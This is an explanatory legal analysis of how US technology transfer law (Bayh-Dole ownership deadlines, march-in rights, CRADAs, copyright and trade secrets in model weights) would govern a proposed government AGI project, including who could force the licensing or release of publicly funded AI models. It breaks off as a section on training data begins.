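# Technology transfer law and a government AGI project: what would push publicly funded AI models into commercial use

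## Technology transfer law and the idea of a state AI project

Technology transfer is the movement of inventions, software and know-how from publicly funded research to outside users, usually through a licence, joint research or a new company. In the United States, two laws set its basic terms. Congress passed both in 1980, decades before anyone could train a large AI model. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act made transfer part of federal laboratories' work. The Bayh-Dole Act let universities, non-profits and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal money.

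Since 2024 a congressional commission, a senator and a number of commentators have proposed that the government pay for, buy into or take over the most advanced AI work. Several of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all intellectual tasks. A state AI project, which the government would both fund and direct, would in most versions count as public research and be subject to technology transfer law. How much of that law applies depends on the project's form, which varies considerably between proposals.

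### Rights, weights and laboratories

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. Copyright protects an original work, including computer code, against copying as soon as someone writes it down, but it doesn't protect the underlying ideas. A trade secret is information that has value because its owner keeps it confidential. The protection lasts as long as the secrecy does, and it doesn't stop a rival from working out the information independently. A licence is the owner's permission to use any of these, often for a fee. It can be exclusive to one user or open to many, and it can limit what the user does.

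An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file containing the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it, for instance by training away its safeguards. Most leading companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone can download and the developer cannot take back.

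Federal laboratories are either government-operated or contractor-operated. Federal employees staff government-operated laboratories, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. At a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, while a university, non-profit or company runs the laboratory under a management contract and employs the scientists. Nearly all the Department of Energy's national laboratories work this way, including the ones that design nuclear weapons. In *Technology Transfer*, a briefing for Congress, Schacht (2006) reported that more than 700 federal laboratories received about a third of federal research spending, and that their results might have uses well beyond the missions they were funded to serve.

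### Why Congress acted in 1980

Before 1980, each federal agency had its own policy on inventions made with its money. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes these policies as a maze of rules for companies that wanted to use the inventions. According to the Dole Archive's *Problem to Policy*, the technology transfer manager of a large research university told Senator Birch Bayh that inconsistent government rules had kept the university from patenting several important discoveries. Bayh held hearings and then drafted a bill with Senator Bob Dole.

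Supporters of the bill relied heavily on the fact that federal agencies held about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them. GAO compares this with a rate of 25 to 30 percent in the small number of cases in which the government had let companies keep ownership. Supporters concluded that agencies made poor owners, and that an invention would reach the market sooner if its owner stood to gain by selling it. People still make this argument, with slightly different numbers. The Dole Archive gives fewer than 4 percent. *Comments to NIST on Rights to Federally Funded Inventions* (2021), from ITIF, a think tank that defends the act, gives less than 5 percent of as many as 30,000 patents in 1978. It also cites a finding by Elmer Staats, a former Comptroller General, that no drug had come to market when the government took patents away from universities. Critics dispute what the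 licensing figure proves, but it matters here because it was the case Congress heard.

Turning a laboratory result into a product often costs far more than the research did, and a company will hesitate to spend that money if competitors can copy the outcome. A patent, or an exclusive licence to one, removes that worry. Bayh-Dole therefore gives ownership of an invention to the small business, university or non-profit that made it, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that this ownership serves as the incentive for private development. A 1987 executive order extended the policy to contractors of any size, which matters for AI because the likely contractors are among the largest companies in the world.

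The U.S. Congress' *Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980* (1980) dealt with the government's own laboratories. Its opening findings state that many discoveries occur in universities and federal laboratories, but that their commercial or public use depends largely on business and labour. The act gave the laboratories a duty to help put their discoveries to use but few tools for doing so. The main tool came in 1986, when the Federal Technology Transfer Act created the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Technology Transfer Legal Authorities Timeline*. Under a CRADA, a laboratory and an outside partner do research together and agree in advance who will own what. The laboratory can contribute people, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay the partner. At first only government-operated laboratories could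 sign these agreements. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 extended them to contractor-operated laboratories, which allowed the weapons laboratories to do joint research with industry on the same terms.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 1,635 privately owned US patents from publicly funded research in 1981 and 7,911 in 2020. They never made up more than 2.6 percent of all US patents in a year. CSET also notes a long-standing complaint that the law lets private owners profit from research that taxpayers funded. A companion CSET summary puts the share for AI patents at about 3 percent in 2020, down from earlier years. Patents are a rough measure of AI development because companies keep so much secret, but the low share suggests that little commercial AI has come through this system, and a state AI project would greatly increase that amount.

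### What a state AI project might look like

The government is currently a customer of private AI companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complains that the Pentagon buys access to AI models without controlling them, since private companies train, test and further develop them under their own rules. The proposals below would all change that relationship, some far more than others.

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners spelled out two actions. One was to provide broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre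 companies. The other was to give the project a "DX rating", the top priority in the defence supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders first. The proposal is therefore for a contracting programme. The original Manhattan Project also relied heavily on contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Neither of the two recommended actions settles who would own the resulting models.

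Officials have since made the same comparison. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The programme closest to that description is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led effort to speed up research with AI. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July 2026.

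During 2026, discussion shifted from contracts to ownership, including among people in the industry. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mused publicly that building AGI might be better as a government project. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir had warned his peers that supporters of nationalising the laboratories have the momentum.

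The mildest version makes the government a shareholder in companies that remain private. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. The shares would go into a public fund and carry votes and an equal number of seats on each board, enough for the government to block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders argues that the public should share the proceeds because AI companies built their models on humanity's accumulated writing and research, which is close to the old complaint about Bayh-Dole. According to the Cato Institute (2026), President Trump has floated a looser "partnership" in which the public would get pieces of the companies.

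Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, though only if the companies first fail financially. They would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become a public body like the national laboratories, and the data centres would run like a water or power utility. A drafter would have to clarify whether the government or a contractor would operate the laboratory. The essay speaks of government agencies with pay in line with the civil service, which describes a government-operated laboratory, but most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are contractor-operated, and their scientists are not civil servants.

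The most drastic proposal is seizure. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it in a column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and explained in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that he wants the owners to get nothing. He rejects the model of France, which paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. He would use the Defense Production Act, the same 1950 law that underlies the DX rating. But the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so a confiscation without payment would be challenged in court immediately.

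The fullest case for leaving AI in private hands is the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Its main argument is that officials would end up choosing which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow, and that companies would then compete for official favour instead of customers. It also warns that a government with a stake in a model could threaten free speech by influencing what the model produces. To show how such stakes work in practice, it cites US Steel, where the Trump administration used its special share to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. R Street prefers to address the real problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

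These objections apply most strongly to ownership and less to a contracting programme, which leaves several rival companies in business, although somebody still has to choose the contractors. The worry about officials picking winners also applies directly to technology transfer, since a laboratory picks a winner when it grants an exclusive licence.

Opposition also comes from the left. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) treats AI as a tool for cheapening labour and concentrating power, whoever owns it. If that is right, a public project that licensed its models to employers would only spread these harms.

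The table shows what each form would mean for the results. The last two columns follow from the statutes, not the proposals, and describe defaults that Congress or a contract could change.

| Form | Proposal | Who would normally own new inventions | Transfer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with AI companies | USCC | The companies, with a licence for the government | Bayh-Dole policy for inventions; contract terms for software and data |
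| Government as shareholder | Senator Sanders | The companies | None that the shares alone would trigger |
| Government-operated laboratory | Schneier and Sanders, on one reading | The government | Stevenson-Wydler, the licensing rules for federal patents, CRADAs under the 1986 law |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Schneier and Sanders, on the other reading | Usually the operating contractor | Bayh-Dole policy through the management contract, CRADAs under the 1989 law |
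| Seizure | Ackerman | Depends on who runs the companies afterwards | For patents the government took over, probably the federal licensing rules; Bayh-Dole only for work it funded later |
| No state project | R Street Institute | The companies | Purchase terms for whatever agencies buy |

### A duty to use, and reasons to withhold

Participants in the 1980 debate assumed that an unlicensed invention was wasted. If an agency left a drug patent unlicensed, nobody could buy the drug. That assumption no longer holds for the most capable AI models, and some of the people who build them doubt it. Shortly before Thanksgiving 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of a later Axios article, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed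 part of this. Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases.

A state AI project that held a model back would have to justify doing so under statutes on the use of public research. A private company that did the same would answer to its investors and customers, but not to those statutes, because no public research is involved. Stevenson-Wydler gives the federal government a continuing responsibility to ensure full use of the results of its research spending. Bayh-Dole gives the funding agency a march-in right, which lets it require the owner of a publicly funded invention to license it to others if the owner fails any of several tests, including one on whether the owner is putting the invention to use. A company that wanted the project's technology, or a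 member of Congress who wanted a return on it, could cite both laws.

Supporters of a state project disagree about what they would want from technology transfer. Schneier and Sanders favour open and transparent models, so for them transfer is the purpose of the project. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, which is hard to reconcile with licensing it. The Commission's argument about a race with China supports both keeping the weights from rivals and getting the technology into American industry quickly. Nuclear precedent is of limited help. Gibbons quotes two other experts who point out that no nuclear weapons capability was ever released to the public for anyone to use and improve.

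A project could put its technology into commercial use without publishing the model's weights. It could sell access to a model on its own servers, or license a chip design or a training method and keep the model itself. The Stevenson-Wydler Act also requires the government to strive to transfer its technology only "where appropriate". For a project that Congress had funded on grounds of safety or national security, the hard questions are who decides what is appropriate and how much pressure the laboratories, their operators and the AI companies could put on that decision.

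## Working out who owns an invention and when a licence can be compelled

The owner of an invention initially decides who may use it, so anyone drafting the terms of a state AI project has to settle ownership early. The Bayh-Dole Act (35 U.S.C. §§ 200–212) is the starting point for most research that the government pays others to do. Ownership under the act depends on meeting a series of deadlines, and the government keeps some rights in the invention.

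### The steps to ownership

The act covers only a "subject invention", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes as an invention that a contractor "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" in work under a funding agreement. A funding agreement is a contract, grant or cooperative agreement for research or development that the government pays for, wholly or in part. Subcontracts count too, and "contractor" includes a university with a grant. An agency that only buys access to a finished model has not signed a funding agreement. The invention must also be of a kind that patent law can protect. A new training method might qualify, but a file of weights probably would not, and copyright and the contract's data rights matter more for weights.

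To reduce an invention to practice is to make it work. Because of the "or" in the definition, an invention conceived before the funding can still be covered, as National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* points out. If an AI company thinks of a new training method at its own expense but first gets it to work on a computing cluster that the project pays for, the method is a subject invention. The company could have avoided this by running a smaller test with its own money beforehand. National Law Review advises companies to build their key technology this way before they take federal funds, and the leading AI companies can easily afford to. A drafter who wants the government to have rights in the most valuable methods should therefore make each company list what it brings into the project, and should negotiate the use of those methods separately.

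Once a subject invention exists, the contractor faces four deadlines, which come partly from the act and partly from regulations:

- It must tell the funding agency about the invention within two months after the inventor describes it in writing to the contractor's patent staff.
- Within two years of telling the agency, it must elect title, meaning state in writing that it wants to own the invention. The agency can shorten this period if somebody has already published, sold or publicly used the invention, because that starts a one-year limit on seeking a US patent.
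- It must file a patent application within one year of electing title, or before the limit on seeking a patent runs out if that comes sooner.
- If it files a provisional application, which is an inexpensive placeholder, the full application must follow within 10 months instead of the usual 12.

A contractor that misses a deadline can lose title to its invention. In 2004 a federal appeals court let the Army take title to a gas mask from Campbell Plastics, a small manufacturer that had described its invention piecemeal in progress reports and never on the required form. Agencies are usually more forgiving. National Law Review's *iEdison* explains that threatening letters tend to come from staff clearing alerts in iEdison, the online reporting system, and that a contractor can normally fix the problem by entering the missing information. The rules also confuse people who want to comply. After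 GAO recommended clearer guidance on what a report must contain, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, published a sample form in March 2026. An AI company would probably find compliance harder than a university does, since its engineers may try many small improvements in a week without thinking of any as an invention.

These deadlines push towards a patent, and a patent application normally becomes public after 18 months. That is awkward for AI companies, which keep many of their training methods secret. A company that elects title to a subject invention must apply for a patent or the government may take the title, so the act offers no way to keep both the ownership and the secret. Section 205 lets an agency withhold details of an invention from the public, but only for a reasonable time while somebody prepares the application.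 To keep a dangerous method from spreading, a project would have to use other legal tools, such as classification, because the ordinary procedure would end in publication.

The act also does not automatically give an employer title to its employees' inventions. The Supreme Court ruled on this in 2011, in a dispute over a method of measuring HIV in blood. A Stanford University researcher had agreed to assign his inventions to Stanford in the future. While learning a technique at a company called Cetus, he signed a form that assigned the resulting inventions to Cetus immediately. The Department of Justice supported Stanford, but the assignment to Cetus prevailed. The regulations now require contractors to obtain written assignments from their staff. AI researchers often change employers or work for two at once, so a project should check the wording of those assignments before anyone starts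 work.

### What the government keeps

When a contractor elects title, the funding agency receives a government-use licence. The U.S. Code describes it as nonexclusive, irrevocable and "paid-up", meaning the government owes no royalties. The licence lets the government use the invention anywhere in the world, or have someone else use it on the government's behalf. If one AI company owned a training method, the Pentagon could hire a competitor to train a military model with that method, and the owner could not object. The competitor could not rely on the licence for its commercial products.

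A separate law, section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, goes further by covering all patents, including those from purely private research. A patent owner cannot stop a use that the government has authorised for itself and can only sue for reasonable compensation. Because of these two provisions, the government rarely needs to force a licence to meet its own needs. Compulsory licensing matters mainly when someone other than the government wants to sell a product.

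Under section 204, a non-profit or small business may not grant an exclusive right to use or sell a subject invention in the United States unless the licensee agrees to manufacture the resulting products substantially in the country. The funding agency can waive this requirement if the owner has tried and failed to find a licensee willing to do this, or if domestic manufacture isn't commercially feasible. Section 204 does not bind large companies, although an agency can write a similar duty into their contracts. The wording suits goods better than software. It covers products made "through the use of" an invention, so a company with an exclusive licence to a training method might have to train its models in American data centres. The parties should settle this in the licence, which would take only a sentence.

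### How the inventor's employer changes the owner

Bayh-Dole governs research by outside organisations. The main rule for the government's own staff is Executive Order 10096, which President Truman issued in 1950. Under it, the government owns an invention that a federal employee makes during working hours, with government resources or in connection with official duties. If the government contributed too little to justify taking the whole invention, the employee can keep it and the government gets a licence.

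For universities, other non-profits and small businesses, the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* section establishes the right to elect title. An agency can restrict that right in four situations:

- The contractor has no place of business in the United States or is under the control of a foreign government.
- The agency makes an exceptional-circumstances determination.
- An intelligence authority decides that its security requires the restriction.
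- The contract is for running an Energy Department facility that works mainly on nuclear weapons or naval reactors, and the invention comes from those programmes.

The intelligence exception could cover much of a state AI project if an intelligence agency ran it. The exception for weapons facilities is narrower than it looks and probably would not cover an AI method from a weapons laboratory's general computing research.

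The act's right to elect title does not cover large companies. They rely instead on a memorandum of 18 February 1983, in which President Reagan told agencies to offer contractors of any size the same terms as far as the law allowed, and on Executive Order 12591 of 1987, which repeated the instruction. A later president could withdraw both without Congress. Section 210(c) of the act requires every funding agreement to include the government-use licence and march-in rights, whatever the size of the company. A large AI company under an ordinary research contract would therefore own its inventions on much the same terms as a university.

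The phrase "as far as the law allowed" matters a great deal at the Energy Department because, under the Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act of 1974, the government takes title to inventions made under the department's contracts unless the department waives its claim. Bayh-Dole overrides this for non-profits and small businesses, but large companies still need a waiver. A company can request one in advance for everything it may invent under the contract, or later for a particular invention. The department considers the company's share of the cost, among other things, and usually attaches conditions such as manufacture in the United States. It also grants class waivers to whole groups of contractors. The Honeywell subsidiary that runs Sandia National Laboratories has a contract with such a waiver. The department's role in a state AI project would therefore give it bargaining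 power over AI companies that the Pentagon would not have by default.

An agency can avoid these rules by using an other transaction agreement, a research or prototype agreement outside ordinary procurement law. Issues in Science and Technology's *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* explains that Bayh-Dole does not apply to such agreements and that Congress has gradually allowed more research agencies to use them. NASA has had the authority since 1958, and the National Science Foundation is now trying it in a programme called X-Labs. The parties negotiate ownership, so the government could insist on owning every invention, or it could end up with no march-in right and only a narrow licence. Leading AI companies would have strong bargaining power because the government would have few alternative suppliers.

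| Inventor's employer | Who normally owns the invention | Basis | What the government has if it isn't the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | The government | Executive Order 10096 | A licence, where the employee keeps the invention |
| University, other non-profit or small business | The employer, if it elects title in time | Bayh-Dole Act | Government-use licence and march-in right |
| Non-profit operating contractor | The contractor, with exceptions for weapons and naval reactor work | Bayh-Dole Act, through the management contract | Government-use licence and march-in right |
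| Commercial operating contractor of an Energy Department laboratory | The government, unless the contract includes a waiver, as it often does | 1974 energy research act | Government-use licence, march-in right and the waiver's conditions |
| Large company with a research contract from most agencies | The company | 1983 memorandum and Executive Order 12591 | Government-use licence and march-in right |
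| Large company with an Energy Department research contract | The government, unless it grants a waiver | 1974 energy research act | Government-use licence, march-in right and the waiver's conditions |
| Company under an other transaction agreement | Whoever the agreement names | The agency's other transaction authority | Whatever the agreement provides |

### One training method with three inventors

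Ownership is harder to work out when several employers share an invention, as they often would in a project that put agencies, laboratories and companies in the same building. For example, a NIST scientist might propose the basic idea for a new method that halves the cost of training a large model. A mathematician at a national laboratory, employed by the university that runs it, might then find a stable version. An engineer from a large AI company might solve the remaining problem of dividing the work among thousands of chips.

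US patent law treats all three as joint inventors if each contributed to the conception of at least one of the patent's claims, the numbered statements of what the patent covers. The contributions need not be equal. A technician who only ran the code on instructions would not qualify. Each inventor starts with a share in the whole patent, and each share then passes to an employer. The NIST scientist's share belongs to the government. The university owns the mathematician's share if it elects title in time. The engineer's share depends on the paperwork:

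- Under an Energy Department research contract without a waiver, the government owns it, and so holds two of the three shares.
- Under a Pentagon research contract, the company owns it, subject to the government-use licence and march-in right.
- Under an other transaction agreement, the owner is whoever the parties chose.
- Under a CRADA, the company would normally own its engineer's share and could negotiate a licence to the rest.

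If the company owns its share, it could build the method into its own products immediately. Section 262 of the patent title lets each co-owner use and sell the invention without the others' consent and without paying them, unless they have agreed otherwise. Courts have applied the same principle to licences, so the company, the university and the government could each give a non-exclusive licence without the others' consent, though the government would have to follow its own licensing procedures.

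An exclusive licence is different because all three owners have to agree to it, so any one of them can block it. A start-up that wanted an exclusive licence to the method to help it raise money would need the AI company's consent, and the company would have good reason to refuse.

Each owner can usually also block a lawsuit, because the co-owners of a patent generally have to sue together. For example, the University of New Mexico's licensing company shared a chip-manufacturing patent with Sandia and sued Intel over it. Sandia's operator declined to join, and in 2014 a federal appeals court confirmed that the case could not go ahead without the operator.

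These defaults are nearly useless to a project that wants to limit who gets the method. Even if an agency refused every licence application, the AI company could license the same method to others, within the limits of export controls. Section 202(e) of the act offers a partial remedy when a federal employee is among the inventors. To consolidate ownership and speed up development, the agency can transfer its rights to a non-federal co-owner or acquire that co-owner's rights, but only if the co-owner is willing to sell. It is much easier to name a single licensor in the project agreement and have everyone accept its decisions before there is anything to license.

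### The power to force a licence

To march in under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section, the funding agency tells the contractor, anyone who has acquired the patent from it, or an exclusive licensee to license the invention to a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. The owner keeps the patent in either case. The agency must first find that action is necessary on at least one of four grounds:

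- The owner has not taken effective steps towards practical application of the invention and isn't likely to within a reasonable time.
- The owner or its licensees are not reasonably satisfying a health or safety need.
- They are not reasonably meeting requirements for public use that federal regulations lay down.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained that promise or a waiver.

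The regulations make the process slow. Before opening a proceeding, the agency has to notify the owner and invite comments. The owner can then submit evidence and arguments once the proceeding opens. If they disagree about important facts, the agency must hold a hearing at which the owner can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The owner then has 60 days to challenge a decision in the Court of Federal Claims. If the decision rests on practical application or public use, the U.S. Code suspends the decision until all appeals are over, but a decision based on health, safety or manufacturing can take effect during an appeal.

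No agency has ever used the march-in provisions to compel a licence. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) counts about a dozen petitions since 1980, all of which agencies declined. Most asked for lower prices on drugs or other medical technology. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance and that relied on three patents from federally funded work at the University of California. The Department of Health and Human Services refused the last of these in March 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that the patents might expire before the lengthy march-in procedure could lower the price. As GAO points out, no court has therefore ever interpreted the march-in provisions, so both sides of the argument about their reach are partly guessing.

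The longest-running disagreement is about price. The definition of practical application requires that an invention's benefits be available to the public "on reasonable terms", and campaigners argue that an unaffordable price is not a reasonable term. NIST accepted part of this argument in a draft framework published in December 2023. Under the draft, agencies could consider price when judging practical application and when judging whether an owner was exploiting a health or safety need. The draft did not define an unreasonable price. Only two of its eight hypothetical cases discussed price, one about water purification and the other about respiratory masks. The three cases about developing drugs did not mention price as a reason to march in.

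NIST received 51,762 comments for or against the draft, about 91 percent of them in favour. Most supporters were worried about drug prices, so the total is better evidence of public anger about those prices than of what the statute permits. All 52 comments from universities opposed the draft, mostly because the universities expected companies to stop licensing inventions that the government might later interfere with. *The Misuse of the Bayh-Dole Act and the Folly of Price Controls* argues that the text and structure of the march-in section rule out using it to reduce prices. It accepts that agencies can impose price conditions in their own licences and grants, and notes that the National Institutes of Health has required affordability plans for patents it owns since October 2025. An agency that wants wide access to a technology is therefore in a much stronger legal position if it writes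 that condition into the agreement at the start.

GAO reported that, as of December 2025, NIST had no timetable for completing the framework because the agencies could not agree. Some officials at the agencies that helped draft it had objected to including price. GAO took no position on whether doing so had a legal basis. Robertson (2026) reports in *US GAO march-in rule analysis angers both sides of debate* that this annoyed both supporters and opponents.

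### The threat against Harvard

The most serious attempt to use the march-in power targeted Harvard University's patents and had nothing to do with drug prices. On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president. He accused the university of breaching the laws and contracts that governed its federally funded research, as IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reported. He announced a compliance review and, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*, said that the department had begun a march-in process. Harvard had until 5 September to prove that it had followed the rules, including the preference for American manufacturing. A Harvard spokesperson told the Taipei Times (2025) that the move was retaliation against the university for defending its rights. The government had already suspended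 more than $2 billion of Harvard's funding while the two sides negotiated a settlement.

Lutnick's letter combined two powers that the law firm MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* separates. He threatened to license Harvard's patents to others, which is march-in, and to take title to inventions that Harvard had failed to disclose or elect title to on time. Taking title is harsher because Harvard would lose the patent. It is also legally simpler, since the government needs to prove only a missed deadline, not one of the four march-in grounds.

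The march-in part of the letter looked weak. Lisa Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that the letter set out no legal theory. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, who wants the government to march in on drug patents, complained that it identified no specific product that was overpriced or in short supply. The statute also gives the right to march in to the agency that funded the invention, and the largest federal funder of Harvard's research, the National Institutes of Health, is not part of the Commerce Department.

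The government does not seem to have carried out the threat. Robertson wrote in March 2026 that the Commerce Department was still considering a first use of the power, and Issues in Science and Technology stated in its summer 2026 issue that nobody had ever used it. A threat can still work without being carried out. The law firm Jones Day, in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), reads the letter as a sign that the administration will use march-in as leverage over organisations that take federal money, for purposes unrelated to price. It advises companies to check their patents for this risk and lists artificial intelligence among the affected fields.

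### Could a rival use march-in to reach a withheld model?

Suppose an AI company trains a very capable model under a Pentagon research contract, patents several of the training methods and, with the government's approval, withholds the model from the public. A rival then asks the Pentagon to march in. No agency has ever received a petition like this, so what follows is an inference from the statute and from petitions about medicine.

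The rival would first have to find a subject invention. If federal employees had made the inventions at a government-operated laboratory, the government would own them and march-in rights would not apply. If the company had worked under an other transaction agreement, march-in rights would exist only if the agreement created them. Even under an ordinary contract, the rival would have to connect each patent to federal money. GAO says this can be complex, because some patents fail to disclose federal support or name the wrong agreement. It could be harder still at an AI company whose staff use the same code for government and private work.

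The rival has a plausible argument on practical application. The company is using its methods, but the definition also requires that the benefits be available to the public on reasonable terms, and the public cannot use a model that stays inside the company. The company could reply that it uses the same methods in products already on sale. It might also point out that the definition requires public availability only "to the extent permitted by law or Government regulations". A classification order or an export rule would therefore be a good defence, and a stronger one than a voluntary decision to withhold the model, even for excellent safety reasons. So a project that expects to withhold models should have a formal legal basis for doing so and not rely on its operator's judgement alone.

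The other grounds for compelling a licence are weaker. A rival might cite health or safety needs, claiming that hospitals or network defenders urgently need the model, but the agency would probably answer that releasing it creates the greater danger. The public use ground applies only if a federal regulation requires such use, and the manufacturing ground depends on a promise that a large company may never have had to make.

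The agency decides whether to march in, and in this case it has already approved the decision to withhold the model. The act lets the contractor, the inventor, the patent's new owner or an exclusive licensee appeal, but not a petitioner whose request is refused. In the closest precedent, a company called CellPro, which had lost a patent case over a method of separating stem cells, asked the National Institutes of Health in 1997 to march in on patents that Johns Hopkins University had licensed to a competitor. CellPro already had an approved device on the market and its competitor did not, but the agency refused, partly because Johns Hopkins and its licensee were taking effective steps to bring their own product to market.

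A rival that won a march-in licence would be protected from a patent lawsuit, but the owner wouldn't have to hand over anything. The rival could read the patent's description of the training method without a licence. To build a similar model, it would still have to find its own training data, buy the computing power and work out the many practical details that the patent left out. The weights would stay on the owner's servers as a trade secret, and the march-in section doesn't give an agency the power to order their delivery.

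Drugs have a milder version of this problem. A march-in licence covers only patents that arose from federal funding, and most drugs also depend on other patents. GAO cites an academic study which found that only 18 of 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 depended entirely on patents that disclosed federal support. Jones Day adds that companies protect some drugs mainly as trade secrets, which march-in does not cover. A frontier model would be an extreme case, with a few peripheral patents and nearly all of its value in secret files.

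If the company had patented a method that everybody needed and then refused to license it, march-in could remove that obstacle for rivals able to train their own models. They would gain the use of the method but not the company's model. This would still be a problem for a project that withheld its model because the training method was dangerous, since the method would spread anyway.

March-in power is more useful to the government than to any competitor. Several people told GAO that it is valuable because it gives agencies leverage to promote commercial use. In a state AI project, the funding agency would also control the company's contracts and perhaps its access to computing power, so even a weak march-in claim could be hard to ignore. One administration could use this leverage to press for a model's commercial release, and a later one could use it to press for something else. The agreement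 can reduce this uncertainty by specifying which inventions the company must license, to whom, and under what conditions it may refuse. If the government wants a copy of the model's weights, the contract has to provide for that too, because owning every patent in the project would not entitle it to the file.

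## Working out which rules cover weights, code and training data

Copyright, trade secret law and, above all, the contract determine what an agency may do with a model's weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that the main federal intellectual property statutes define neither "model weights" nor "training data", so lawyers must fit both into older categories.

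### What protects each part of a model

US patent law protects processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. A file of weights is a long list of numbers and almost certainly fits none of these categories. A training method can qualify as a process, but only if it does more than apply known mathematics. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that nobody can patent the mere use of ordinary machine learning on a new kind of data. Later that year the Patent Office was more receptive to a Google DeepMind application that described a way to teach a model new tasks without making it worse at old ones.

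| Part | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret | What the contract has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Almost certainly not | Unsettled | Yes, while they stay secret | Whether the government gets a copy, and what it may do with it |
| Training code | Only for methods that the code carries out | Yes, unless federal employees wrote it | Yes, while it stays secret | Delivery, permitted uses and release |
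| Training data | No | Often, but mostly owned by outsiders | Yes, for a private collection | Permission to copy, and limits on reuse of government data |
| Training methods | Yes, if new and specific enough | No | Yes, until a patent application becomes public | Ownership of inventions |
| Staff know-how | No | No | Specific secrets, but not general skill | Training, advice and confidentiality |

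The standard federal clauses on data rights, which are the contract terms for software and technical information, cover only recorded information. They give the government no claim to engineers' unrecorded know-how, such as which training problems they can safely ignore. If a project needs one company to teach another contractor how to train the first company's model, the contract has to require that teaching as a service.

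### Whether anyone can own the copyright in weights

Copyright requires a human author, a rule the Copyright Office reaffirmed in January 2025 (Neal & Leroy, *Taking a Closer Look*). The federal appeals court in Washington agrees, and the Supreme Court declined to revisit the rule in 2026 (Ham, *Can AI-Generated Works Be Copyrighted?*). The Washington case concerned a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author, and it did not decide whether people can copyright a set of weights they claim as their own work.

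People who argue that copyright covers weights could compare training to compiling. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions, which copyright covers even though no person wrote them out. Likewise, a developer chooses the data, the structure of the model and the training settings, and a computer then produces the weights.

The comparison with compiled code is weak because a compiler translates something that a person has already expressed. Nobody chose the individual numbers in a weights file or could have predicted them. The Copyright Office's position on prompts also counts against copyright in weights. Ham reports that, under this position, even detailed instructions to an AI system don't make the user the author of what it produces. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and a court might well decide that weights are one or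 the other. Copyright in weights looks unlikely, but a drafter can't safely assume either answer until a court has ruled.

Whether copyright covers weights matters most if a project publishes them. Developers of open-weight models often attach a licence that forbids certain uses. If they own a copyright, they can sue anyone who copies the file and ignores the terms. Without copyright, the terms bind only people who agreed to them, and someone who got the file from a third party may not have. Publication also ends any trade secret protection. Licence terms are therefore not a reliable way to keep a published model away from people who would misuse it.

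Lack of copyright matters less for weights that stay private. Under trade secret law, a company can still sue a thief or an employee who breaches confidentiality, and the government can still agree by contract how it will use them.

### Training on other people's work

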